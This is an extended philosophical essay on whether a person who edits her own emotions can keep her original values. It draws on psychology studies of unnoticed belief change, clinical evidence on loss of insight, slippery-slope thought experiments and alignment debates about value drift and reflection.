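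Receipts are much better evidence than students' own reports of what they eat, but the researchers couldn't say which part of the teaching mattered. The argument may have persuaded the students, or they may have wanted to fit in with their classmates. Receipts also can't show whether the argument was right, and whether the students reasoned better depends partly on that. A clever lecture that led them to eat more factory-farmed meat would not be a success for reason. The experiment at least shows that moral reasoning, in a classroom, isn't always an excuse for what people were going to do anyway.

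Schwitzgebel (2014) concluded in *The moral behavior of ethicists and the role of the philosopher* that professional ethicists seem to behave no differently from other people of similar background, though they hold stricter views on some issues. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* describes one of the studies behind this conclusion, a count of missing philosophy books in 32 academic libraries. Obscure ethics books, which mostly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Missing books are a crude measure of character, but a person who reasons her way to a demanding moral view still should not assume that she will act on it.

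Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, proposed that reasoning evolved for argument, because people need to persuade others and avoid being misled by them. This would explain why reasoning succeeds in some settings and fails in others. On this theory, people would be expected to be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments, because an opponent will point out the flaws, and much stricter when they judge other people's arguments.

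Groups outperform individuals on some problems. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, students tried a logic puzzle that most people get wrong, in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Nine per cent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. The groups did too well for this to be explained entirely by a single member who knew the answer persuading the others.

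Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested the theory more directly. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then used a trick like the one in the choice-blindness experiments to present some people's own arguments as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right.

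The participants in Trouche and colleagues' study were already able to spot the flaw in their own argument, but didn't do so until they thought the argument was someone else's. A person limited to introspection and careful reasoning can't ask a friend to check her argument. She could put it away for a month and try to read it as though someone else had written it, but she would still know it was hers, and Trouche and colleagues had to deceive people about whose argument they were reading to get their result.

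### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long known that any single moral judgement may be mistaken. They usually address this with a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person revises whichever is easier to give up, and continues until the principles and judgements agree.

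For example, the careful self-modifier may hold that guilt is pointless when it can't change what has happened. She also thinks badly of a driver who injures a child through carelessness and feels nothing afterwards. These views conflict, because the driver's guilt could not undo the injury. She decides that her view of the driver is right, and that guilt can have value as a way of taking a wrong seriously. Having used a case to correct a principle, she may then use the revised principle to correct her reaction to another case. She feels guilty for winning a promotion over a colleague, but she competed fairly, so there is no wrong to take seriously and she can let that guilt go.

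Rini explains that Rawls, in a 1951 essay, limited the starting points of his method to considered judgements, meaning confident and stable judgements about fairly easy cases from ordinary life, made with attention to the facts. He also expected a reasonable person to know her own biases and try to allow for them. Someone following these standards would discard a wavering reaction to a runaway boxcar. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen similarly defends the usual methods of ethics, arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers them.

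Rawls's emphasis on ordinary cases suits someone thinking about her guilt over her brother, since that is an ordinary case. His other tests help her less, because she has to judge for herself whether her opinions are confident and stable. The philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no harder to sway than the others.

### A consistent result from a distorted start

The standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs fit together gives no reason to trust them unless some were credible to begin with. Kelly and McGrath (2010) imagine someone whose considered judgement is that people should occasionally kill at random. He might follow the method faultlessly and bring all his other views into line with that judgement.

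Norman Daniels, who defends the method, replies that people should also consider rival moral theories and what science shows about human beings. Someone who learns that the order in which people consider cases affects their moral judgements can then give less weight to judgements that might depend on it. This gives her more ways to find an error, but she still has to decide how much each consideration matters, and if her judgement is distorted, she may decide that badly too.

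Much of this objection doesn't apply to a person who only wants to preserve her values, because she isn't trying to discover the correct morality. By the standard of prior endorsement, the judgements she starts from can be unusual as long as they represent her values.

Suppose she considers the edit after three weeks of bad sleep and a quarrel with her brother. She judges that he exploits her, that his last three requests were manipulative, and that he gets his way because she feels guilty. She then finds a matching principle, that nobody owes anything to people who manipulate them. Her judgments and the principle are consistent, so she makes the edit, even though a month earlier she would have objected to every step of this reasoning.

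Reflective equilibrium is good at correcting a single stray judgement, because the others count against it, but poor at correcting a distortion that has affected them all in the same way. This suggests that it deals better with the effects of the order in which people consider cases than with motivated reasoning. If one memory happened to come first and made a case look worse than it was, twenty other cases may correct that. But if someone wishes to be rid of guilt, the wish affects which twenty cases she thinks of. Order effects may also go uncorrected if people adjust their principles to fit the first few cases they consider, as the philosophers seemed to do in one study but not the other.

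### Feeling less guilty, or less angry

With guilt, she knows which answer she wants, so she should decide what would count in favour of keeping it before she looks for evidence. She might choose whether guilt has led her to phone her brother in the past year. If her phone records show that it almost never has, she can ask the question from the death-penalty experiment, which is whether she would have taken the records as seriously if they had shown the opposite. She can also go through the cases for and against the edit in one order this week and in the reverse order next month. If her answer changes, she has no settled view and should leave her guilt alone for now.

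Anger is harder, because her wishes about it may depend on whether she is angry. On Sunday she remembers how exhausting it is to be furious with her employer and would gladly be less angry. On Monday he humiliates a colleague in a meeting, and she thinks anyone who wasn't furious would be a coward. Both judgements feel obvious when she makes them. She can't simply trust the one she made while calm, since calm people can be complacent about a wrong that isn't in front of them.

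She could try to reconcile the two judgements. Her anger about the colleague responds to a real injustice and might make her speak up, while her anger about losing her parking space does neither. She could adopt the principle that anger is worth keeping when it responds to a wrong and moves her to do something about it. This would fit both judgements, and she could accept it on Sunday and on Monday. But if the only edit available reduces every kind of anger equally, the principle gives her a reason to refuse it.

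## Whether people notice that their values have changed

Premise 4 of the stepwise argument is that the careful self-modifier can tell afterwards whether a change went as she foresaw. Suppose an edit has made her less afraid of her employer, and a month later she introspects to check the result. She has to compare what she cares about now with what she cared about before the edit. She can examine her present values, within the usual limits of introspection, but she has to remember the old ones.

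### Why being glad of a change proves little

Asking herself whether she is glad she made the edit would be easier, but like the contented drug taker, she may be glad only because the edit changed the standard she judges it by.

Her approval of the edit may be only weak evidence that it was harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance that the edit damaged something she cared about, and that 90 per cent of people are glad after a harmless edit. If 90 per cent are also glad after a damaging one, her gladness leaves the chance at 1 in 20. If only 30 per cent are, it lowers the chance to about 1 in 58. So she needs to know how often people are glad after damaging edits, and edits that change values may please nearly everyone who has them.

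Regret is better evidence that a person's values have changed. Someone who dislikes what she has become must still hold enough of her old values to object, unless the change has made her gloomy about everything.

### Remembering an old opinion

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their views on bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. The researchers then put students who agreed with one another into small discussion groups. Each group included someone working for the researchers, who argued hard for the opposite view, and the students tended to move towards it. When the students tried to recall their original answers, their recollections were closer to their new opinions than to what they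 had said. They had given those answers only a couple of weeks earlier, according to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*.

Wolfe and Williams looked for the same effect in beliefs, meaning judgements about what is true rather than feelings about it. At the start of term, students rated how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students with a clear view (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) to take part. Between six and eleven weeks later, 128 students in the first experiment and 117 in the second read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words about the research, randomly assigned to agree or disagree with their belief. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term.

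In the table, 1 stands for the strongest form of a student's original view, whichever side it was on, and 5 for being unsure.

| Text and experiment | Belief at start of term | Belief after reading | Starting belief as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with student, first | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Disagreed with student, second | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreed with student, first | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
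| Agreed with student, second | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing text moved by about 1.8 points on average but remembered moving by only 0.44, about a quarter of the real change. These figures slightly exaggerate their mistake, because the researchers had picked people with strong answers, and some would have given milder ones the second time whatever they read. Even students who read a text supporting their own side became slightly less extreme. If we subtract that movement from the other group's figures, the students who read an opposing text were still unaware of 60 to 70 per cent of their change.

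Careful reading didn't seem to help. In the second experiment, students studied the text as they would for an exam and could take notes. Those who remembered more of the text's evidence were no better at remembering what they had believed before reading it, though Wolfe and Williams warn against drawing strong conclusions from a failure to find a relationship.

The researchers chose spanking partly because few of the students had children, so their views were probably not firm. Some may have formed an opinion only when they first saw the question, which would have left them little to remember later. A woman's love for her brother is much more firmly established than such an opinion, and nobody in these experiments had to recall anything like it. The results are more worrying for principles that she seldom has to apply.

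### Working backwards from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross explained why memory fails in this way. People usually work out what they used to think from what they think now and an assumption about how much someone like them would have changed, rather than by looking up a stored record. If they assume that the attitude is stable, they conclude that they have always thought roughly what they think now. On Ross's reading, the students who had discussed bussing made this assumption, and it misled them because their attitudes had changed.

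Someone who assumes their views have changed can also be wrong. Wolfe and Williams discuss experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. Participants often say that their opinions have hardened, but their ratings before and after reading usually don't show this.

If Ross is right, a person who carefully edits her own mind will tend to make both mistakes. She edited her fear of her employer, so she expects it to have changed and may remember being more frightened than she was. She didn't edit her feelings about her brother, so she will assume they haven't changed and remember having always felt as she does now. She would then overestimate the intended effect and miss the side effect, which is the one she most needs to find.

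Wolfe and Williams offer a simpler explanation that may also be true. People trying to recall an old belief use whatever comes to mind most easily, and after they read 1,900 words on one side of a question, that text comes to mind most easily. If they are right, a vivid memory from before the edit, such as the evening she drove across the country because her brother was ill, might help her recall her old values. But it is easier to remember making the journey than to remember how much she wanted to make it, and she may fill in the motive from how she feels now.

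### What patients and their carers report

A poor memory is less of a problem if she can see what she is like today, but some changes may affect that ability too. Parkinson's patients whose drugs have made them impulsive offer a useful test, because their accounts of themselves can be compared with what the people who live with them have noticed.

Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, compared patients' answers to a questionnaire with those of 64 carers. The carers' estimates were much higher than the patients' for hypersexuality (55 versus 17 per cent), compulsive overuse of Parkinson's drugs (31 versus 3 per cent) and punding, an absorption in pointless repetitive activity (22 versus 9 per cent). Baumann-Vogel and colleagues concluded that patients underestimate these problems.

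*Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, a newer comparison of 42 Scandinavian patients with their carers, found no such pattern. Twenty patients gave themselves a higher total score than their carer did, 17 a lower one, and five the same one. Patients and their carers often disagreed widely. Three patients scored above the threshold for hypersexuality although their carers had noticed no sign of it. The patients in the earlier study had been ill for longer, about 12 years on average against fewer than 8, and doctors and families may have become more alert to the problem since then.

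Neither study can distinguish patients who don't notice a change from those who notice it and keep quiet. A man may know that he is gambling and hide it because he is ashamed or fears his doctor will reduce a drug that lets him walk. Some researchers on the Scandinavian study had seen worse problems in these patients than the patients or their carers reported.

In *The Role of Self-Awareness and Cognitive Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease*, 17 patients with an active impulse-control disorder showed at least as much self-awareness as 17 patients without one. They were more likely to say they acted without thinking, and they rated their own everyday problems with planning and self-control about as severely as their carers did. But some of them came from a treatment trial for these disorders, and people who volunteer for treatment presumably know that something is wrong.

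The researchers add that people can be aware of a behaviour without recognising it as a problem. A man may know exactly how much he lost at the casino last week and see nothing wrong with it, without noticing that he now judges it by a different standard. Someone carefully changing her own mind could likewise notice that she phones her brother less often, and conclude that she used to phone him too much.

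### Losing insight along with the values

The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a brain disease, can make people dishonest, unsympathetic and careless of social rules. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (2005), Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues studied how patients saw their own personalities. Loss of insight was then one of the core criteria for diagnosing the disease. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that patients usually have little or no sense of the changes that their relatives describe. Some remain indifferent even when a doctor tells them what their behaviour has done to their families.

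*Authenticity and brain health* mentions one possible reason, which is that patients have difficulty updating what they know about themselves. A man who used to be generous may still describe himself that way because he is relying on an old description. The students made the reverse mistake about spanking when they remembered their past views as similar to their present ones, but they too concluded that not much had changed.

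How much insight a patient loses may depend on where the damage is. *Insight deficits (anosognosia) in frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease* (Caixeta and Nitrini, 2009) compared 20 patients with frontotemporal dementia to 22 with Alzheimer's disease. Loss of insight was frequent and marked in the frontotemporal group but milder and more variable in the Alzheimer's group, and it was associated with frontal lobe damage. If the same holds for deliberate edits, a small edit to the frontal lobes could be harder to check than a much larger one elsewhere.

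Many researchers also think that people can have insight into one aspect of themselves but not another. For example, *Development of the Clinical Insight Questionnaire* distinguishes someone's insight into their memory from their insight into their diagnosis. So even if the careful self-modifier correctly notices that her concentration has improved, she can't infer that she would notice a loss of sympathy. She also can't settle the matter by asking herself whether her insight is still good, because damage to her insight would make that answer unreliable too.

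### When relatives see a different person

For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 people, mostly patients' spouses and partners, through online support groups and asked them which changes make a patient seem like someone else. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys control of the muscles. Asking relatives helped because many patients don't know they are ill, and those with poor memories can't compare themselves with who they used to be.

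| Average rating by relatives | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three illnesses disrupted daily life about equally, so their severity can't explain why people with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most altered. Relatives also rated how much the patient had changed on a long list of traits, some closely related to morality and others hardly at all. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of whether the patient seemed like a different person. Among patients who were alike in the other respects Strohminger and Nichols measured, each standard deviation of moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived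 identity change, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

Relatives' impressions have weaknesses too. A wife who feels she has lost her husband may judge his honesty more harshly because of it. The relatives had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average, so they too were comparing the present with a distant memory. Still, the illness that most often made a patient seem like a stranger is also the one known for impairing patients' insight. A person can therefore be badly placed to notice the changes in herself that matter most to the people around her.

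### How far illness is a guide

Disease is an imperfect guide to what would happen after a chosen change. Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue over many years and damages planning, language and self-control along with sympathy, which nobody would design an edit to do. The patients also had no reason to watch for a change, whereas a careful self-modifier chooses when to make hers and knows what to look for. But she wanted the edit, so she has a motive the patients lacked to believe that it worked.

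The illness shows that people can lose part of their moral character and the ability to notice the loss at the same time. Whether a given edit would do this depends on what it changes. The Parkinson's drugs are a closer parallel, since patients agree to take them for a limited purpose and can in principle stop. The evidence on whether these patients notice changes in themselves is mixed.

### What people do notice

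People do report some changes accurately. The adults in the end of history study remembered a realistic amount of change in their personalities, though they could still have been wrong about what had changed. Friends and relatives broadly confirmed the increases that users of the coaching app reported. The woman with the stimulator sometimes begged for help, so she must have been at least partly aware of what was happening to her.

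People also regret changes and undo them. Someone who gives up a drug because she dislikes how it makes her treat her family has noticed a change, judged it by her old standard and acted on that judgement, as premise 4 requires. But we would learn little about how reliable the check is by counting such people, because the count would leave out those who never noticed a change. The accurate reports also mostly concern moods, habits and impulses, which people notice in what they do or feel. A change in what someone thinks is worth doing may cause no unpleasant feeling.

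### Sudden and gradual changes

A large change that happens overnight should be easier to notice than the same change spread over years. If the careful self-modifier loved her brother on Tuesday and feels nothing when he rings on Wednesday, she can compare two days she remembers well. Her plans will also stop making sense to her, such as the visit to him for which she has just bought a train ticket.

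*Behind closed doors*, a study of one family, shows how hard gradual change can be to notice, even from outside. The father had frontotemporal dementia, and his family saw him become apathetic and less sympathetic and start to hoard things. Looking back, they thought the first signs had appeared about eight years before his diagnosis, but the changes had been too slow and subtle for them to say exactly when. The father denied that he was ill.

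People may not notice even a sudden change in their values. The students who argued about bussing changed their minds during a discussion and still misremembered their original views. If an overnight edit removed her love for her brother and also made her think such attachments childish, she might be briefly puzzled by the train ticket and then pleased to get a refund.

Gradual change gives a person more time to object, but to use that time she has to remember what she was like at the beginning. If she compares herself only with how she was a month ago, she may find each time that she cares about her brother almost as much as before, and not notice that over the years she has come to care much less.

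## What many small approved changes add up to

Premise 5 of the stepwise argument is that a series of changes is good enough if each change is. Everitt and colleagues proved something like this for a reasoner who always makes the best choice by its original goals. People usually accept a change on weaker grounds, because the result seems tolerable or because the change will very probably do no harm, and a long series of such changes can leave them with values they never meant to adopt.

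### A million dollars a pill

In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the Gandhi who refused to become a murderer gets an offer of $1 million to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to kill. This looks like a good bargain, since a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism is very unlikely to hurt anybody, and Gandhi could save lives by giving the money to charity. He takes the pill, and then gets the same offer again.

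Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi, after sober thought, would take five pills and stop, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he could be sure of still acting as a pacifist. But by the time he decides about the sixth pill, he cares a little less about pacifism, and 90 per cent looks safe enough to him. If every version of him is comfortable with losing another five points, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

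Every Gandhi in the story knows exactly what the pill does and is right that the next few pills would leave him with a character he finds acceptable. The test is flawed because "acceptable to the person choosing" refers to a new person each time. The limit therefore moves down with him, from 95 for the original Gandhi to 90, then 85, and finally zero after 20 rounds of five pills. If the limit had stayed at 95, the sixth pill would have failed the test.

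Prior endorsement is ambiguous in the same way. Each Gandhi approves of the next one, but the first Gandhi does not approve of any from the sixth pill onwards. When someone carefully changes her own mind, her first self's approval is the one that matters, because she wants to keep the values she had before she began.

The slope exists only because each pill changes the attitude that determines whether Gandhi takes another. If each pill instead made him one per cent worse at chess, after fifty pills he would still be as opposed to murder as ever and able to judge whether he had lost too much skill at chess. Alexander concludes more generally that slippery slopes are real wherever a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. An edit that helps the careful self-modifier learn languages is therefore probably safer to repeat than one that reduces her fear, if fear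 helps make her cautious about edits.

### A reformer who goes too far

Gandhi could protect himself by refusing bribes. But in the story in *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013), nobody offers any money, and the person regards the changes as moral improvements.

Armstrong was criticising Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would roughly do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would do this only so far as most of them would then want the same things. Armstrong replied that he wouldn't trust the result even if the AI worked it out from his mind alone. He imagined a series of seven versions of himself.

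1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear boundary, and extends his concern to all living things.
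5. Armstrong 5 finds that life has no clear boundary either, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that the right observer could find beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He resolves to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

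The first Armstrong would never have agreed to this. Armstrong claims only that such a path is possible, not that anyone would really end up there, and he doesn't count it in the seventh version's favor that it started out as him. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values.

The story is harder to dismiss than Gandhi's because each step comes with a reason, and people admire several of those reasons when real reformers give them. Armstrong's readers disagreed about where he went wrong. One blamed the first step, saying that "more altruism" sounds good but is too vague to protect what he cares about. Another blamed the last, saying that it was plainly wrong while the earlier steps had some merit. A third thought that the fifth version was reasoning in a circle, since "worthwhile" already means worth valuing, and that a mind growing more intelligent ought to notice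 this.

Yudkowsky joked about showing the story to a young AI as an example of what not to do, and the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbade it. In another reader's continuation, the human admits that he isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little cleverer, and the AI asks him for a general rule about which upgrades are safe. The careful self-modifier could easily end up needing an upgrade in order to judge whether to have it.

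Lukas Gloor objected that a strange conclusion may follow from a person's own values by steps he hasn't yet understood, so Armstrong 1 should have no vote on it until he has gone through the arguments. The story reminded Gloor of a white man in the eighteenth century refusing to give black people rights because women would be next. He agreed that this particular series was ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each step rather than where it ended.

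This is right as a warning against judging moral arguments by how odd their conclusions sound, but it doesn't show that Armstrong 1 has kept his values. If he were given an accurate description of Armstrong 7, he would object, so the change is drift by the standard of prior endorsement. Calling it drift doesn't settle whether the later self is better, just as it didn't for the man who came to oppose slavery.

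### Small risks multiplied

Gandhi and Armstrong know what each step will do. The effects of real changes are uncertain, which creates a separate problem for premise 5 even if the person's standards stay the same.

Suppose the careful self-modifier makes 100 changes, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving her values. The chance that all 100 preserve them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For ten changes it would be about 90 per cent, and for a thousand about 1 in 23,000. If she wanted a 95 per cent chance of keeping her values through all 100 changes, each change could have only about a 1 in 1,950 risk of failing to preserve them.

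Independence makes a large difference here. Suppose instead that all the edits are dangerous for one reason, which is that about one person in a hundred depends on fear for her affections. Then 99 people in a hundred would come through the whole series unharmed, and the remaining person would be harmed at the start. In that case, fifty good results would be strong evidence that the fifty-first edit was safe. If every edit has its own way of going wrong, fifty good results tell her very little about the next one. (Either way, she needs to be able to recognise a good result, which is premise 4.)

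### A model of drift

A change can also damage her values slightly without destroying them, so it helps to treat the damage as a distance. Let x(t) be her distance from her original values after t changes. Zero is where she began, a positive number means that she cares less about her brother than she did, and a negative one means that she cares more. A simple rule for what happens at each change is

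x(t+1) = (1 − k) × x(t) + b + e.

Here e is a random error, equally likely to push her either way, with a standard deviation of 1. The number b is a steady push in one direction, and k is the share of her accumulated distance that she notices and undoes each time. The figures below are invented to show how the parts of the rule interact. Nobody has measured k or b for a real person. Each entry gives the average distance, followed by the standard deviation. About two thirds of people would end up within one standard deviation of the average.

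| Correction (k) | Steady push (b) | After 100 changes | After 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 100 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 ± 10 | 5,000 ± 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 ± 2.3 | 0 ± 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 ± 2.3 | 5 ± 2.3 |

If errors go uncorrected, the random ones partly cancel, so their spread grows only with the square root of the number of changes. A steady push adds up with every change. Over 400 changes, a push of just 0.05 per change, a twentieth of the typical random error, would move her 20 units on average, as much as the random errors would. She would have almost no chance of detecting it in any single change.

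The order in which she happens to recall memories would mostly add to e, and a wish to be rid of guilt would add to b. Over a long series of changes, a weak wish is therefore more dangerous than a larger amount of random carelessness.

With correction, her average distance from where she began stops growing once the amount she undoes equals the push, which happens at b/k, or 5. She never quite returns to her starting point, but she is no further from it after ten thousand changes than after a hundred.

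This works only because she corrects towards a fixed target, her original values. If she compares herself with what she valued just before the latest change, she can undo that change's error but won't see the distance left over from earlier changes. If she works out her old values from her present ones, as Ross thought people do, she finds no distance to correct, so k is effectively zero.

Partial forgetting is nearly as bad in the long run. Suppose that k is 0.1 and b is 0.5, but that at every change her memory of her original values moves one per cent of the way towards whatever she values now. After 100 changes, her average distance is 8.7 instead of 5. After 10,000, it is about 459 and still rising. The students' memories of their views on spanking moved much further, more than half of the way towards their new opinions, though love for a brother is surely easier to remember.

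One of Armstrong's readers suggested keeping the standard fixed by never deleting Armstrong 1 and having each later version make its case to him before changing any further. The careful self-modifier has no copy of her first self to consult. She could write her values down at the start, but she would later read them with a changed mind. If her note said "be a good sister", she might decide after fifty edits that a good sister leaves her brother alone.

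### Whether reflection pulls people back

Some people think that reflection corrects its own errors. They compare this to a basin of attraction, a valley where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls to the same lowest point. If the right human values have a broad basin around them, people who start with somewhat mistaken values and think carefully will end up with the right ones, and small errors along the way won't matter much.

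Wei Dai questioned this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, while discussing AI systems that defer to human overseers. He pointed out that the overseers may have distorted values, such as giving too much weight to the religion or ideology of their time, and may be wrong about which changes to themselves are safe. They may also have bad preferences about how to revise their preferences. Many people take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs and admire others for being certain, and powerful people often choose advisers who agree with them. People with such habits won't look for errors, so k would stay close to zero.

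Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, guessed that the basin is broad for people who are careful in the right way. Someone can look for mistakes in her reasoning using her current best idea of what counts as a mistake. If she starts close enough to good principles, she may remove errors faster than she adds them. Demski thought this plausible because it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of learning and thinking than about particular values, and because people can see which principles work in practice. He contrasted this with building each new version from the current best guess, which would produce a random walk like the one in the top row of the table. He also said the basin might be wide in some directions and very narrow in others.

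In reply, Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. By his generous estimate, the equivalent of three full-time people were working on the relevant questions in connection with AI. This worry is fair for humanity but applies much less to one unusually careful woman. His earlier point about bad habits of revision does apply to her. If she admires certainty, her best idea of what counts as a mistake will include changing her mind too often, and she will "correct" herself in the wrong direction.

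Dai and Demski disagree about whether people would reach the values they ought to have, but she is trying to stay near the ones she already has. If those aren't at the bottom of the valley, a broad basin would pull her away from them. In discussing his story, Armstrong made the related point that if the process has only a few possible end points, the result depends more on the process than on the values a person started with.

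*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating one person's values would ultimately give the same answers as extrapolating everyone's. Its reasons are that the person would probably want everyone to count, and that selfish desires are easy to satisfy in a universe with so many resources. This would be good for humanity, but it could be good or bad for the careful self-modifier, because her special attachment to her brother would survive only if the shared answers allowed it.

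Demski's claim could be tested, at least in principle. Another participant in the discussion of *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* proposed holding retreats for moral reflection and surveying people beforehand to see how well their starting views predicted their final ones. The same participant wanted to know how much one person's conclusions would vary if she went through the process several times, which would require copies of her.

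In a later post, *Would I think for ten thousand years?*, Armstrong distinguished thinking that solves a problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. He would trust ten copies of himself to spend a week each on ten theorems, but he thought a copy left to think about morality for ten thousand years was almost certain to drift. A reader replied that acting after less thought is not obviously safer, and suggested running many copies, with slightly different starting conditions, for anything from a week to ten thousand years. The reader would want to know how well the copies agreed before hearing their conclusions.

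Agreement among copies would show that random errors hadn't carried them far apart, but it wouldn't reveal anything that had pushed them all in the same direction. In the bottom row of the table, a hundred copies of one woman would end up near 5, and their agreement might easily convince her that 5 was correct.

Dai suggested that the idealised thinker could spend the first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong answered that he would expect to fail at this with only the resources he had inside such a simulation, though he thought a group might succeed. That is one person's guess about himself, but he had spent longer than most people looking for ways such plans go wrong.

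People's values stay fairly stable in ordinary life. This may be because something corrects them when they drift, or equally because the pressures to change are small. If something does correct them, the studies don't show how much of that correction comes from reflection and how much from family, friends and people at work who expect a person to stay the same.

### Differences that grow

Reflection might even push people further apart. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone should expect people's values to converge when they think harder. He calls convergence a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

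One reason for doubt is that moral views that agree about familiar cases can disagree sharply about extreme ones. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's comparison to the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith says that if they had the power, the former would aim at bliss and the latter at nothingness, though the two groups think alike in most other ways.

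A small difference in direction matters more the further someone travels. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions that differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 17 metres apart after a kilometre. In the drift model, k is negative when reflection enlarges differences. If each change increased the existing distance by a tenth, a difference of 0.01 would grow to about 138 after 100 changes, without any further errors.

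Carlsmith also relays Yudkowsky's argument that values lack a protection that beliefs have. When someone has a false belief, her predictions fail and she has a chance to notice, but her values can shift slightly without any prediction failing. Many sets of values may each be consistent and stable under reflection, with nothing in the world to favour one over the others. Applied to Demski's reply, this suggests that good habits of thought will remove errors about what an edit does much more reliably than errors about what is worth wanting.

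Carlsmith pushes the reasoning to a point he clearly finds absurd, where a person can trust only her own values at this exact moment, because reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might alter them slightly. He does not conclude that everyone should fear their own future. He thinks the assumptions behind the argument are all open to question, and that many people would do a decent job of shaping the future.

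His argument is also about agents with enormous power who pursue their values as hard as they can. A woman who slightly changes how she weighs her brother's happiness against his freedom will still phone him on Sundays. If she becomes capable enough to rearrange his whole life, the same slight change could determine whether she does it.

### A fixed stopping line

Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line, and defend it. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give a friend his most valuable possessions, to be destroyed if he took a sixth. The friend is an outside check, but the oath depends only on Gandhi, so someone using only introspection and careful reasoning could use one too.

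Alexander uses a computer game to show why an arbitrary line can hold. He means to go to bed at midnight, but when midnight comes he cares a great deal about the next ten minutes, and losing ten minutes of sleep will hardly matter. At 12:10 he thinks the same, and so on until sunrise. If he compares stopping at midnight with stopping at 12:10, he will always choose 12:10. But if he settled on midnight early in the evening because it was a natural place to stop, he can see the choice as one between stopping then and giving up the only line he was likely to respect, which would probably mean playing all night. That prospect frightens him into switching off the computer.

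A limit on the number of changes has an advantage that *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* doesn't mention, which is that a person can still check it after their values have shifted. Gandhi can count the pills he has taken however little he cares about pacifism. A rule such as "stop when I am noticeably less devoted to my brother than I was at the start" relies on memory and introspection, the faculties most likely to have gone wrong.

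The limit works only if the person stays motivated to respect it. As Alexander notes, 95-per-cent Gandhi would love to reset the limit to 90. Fear of where further changes could end will stop him only while he still dreads that outcome, so it is better to set the limit early. If some of the edits also reduce anxiety or respect for promises, they directly weaken his motivation to keep to it.

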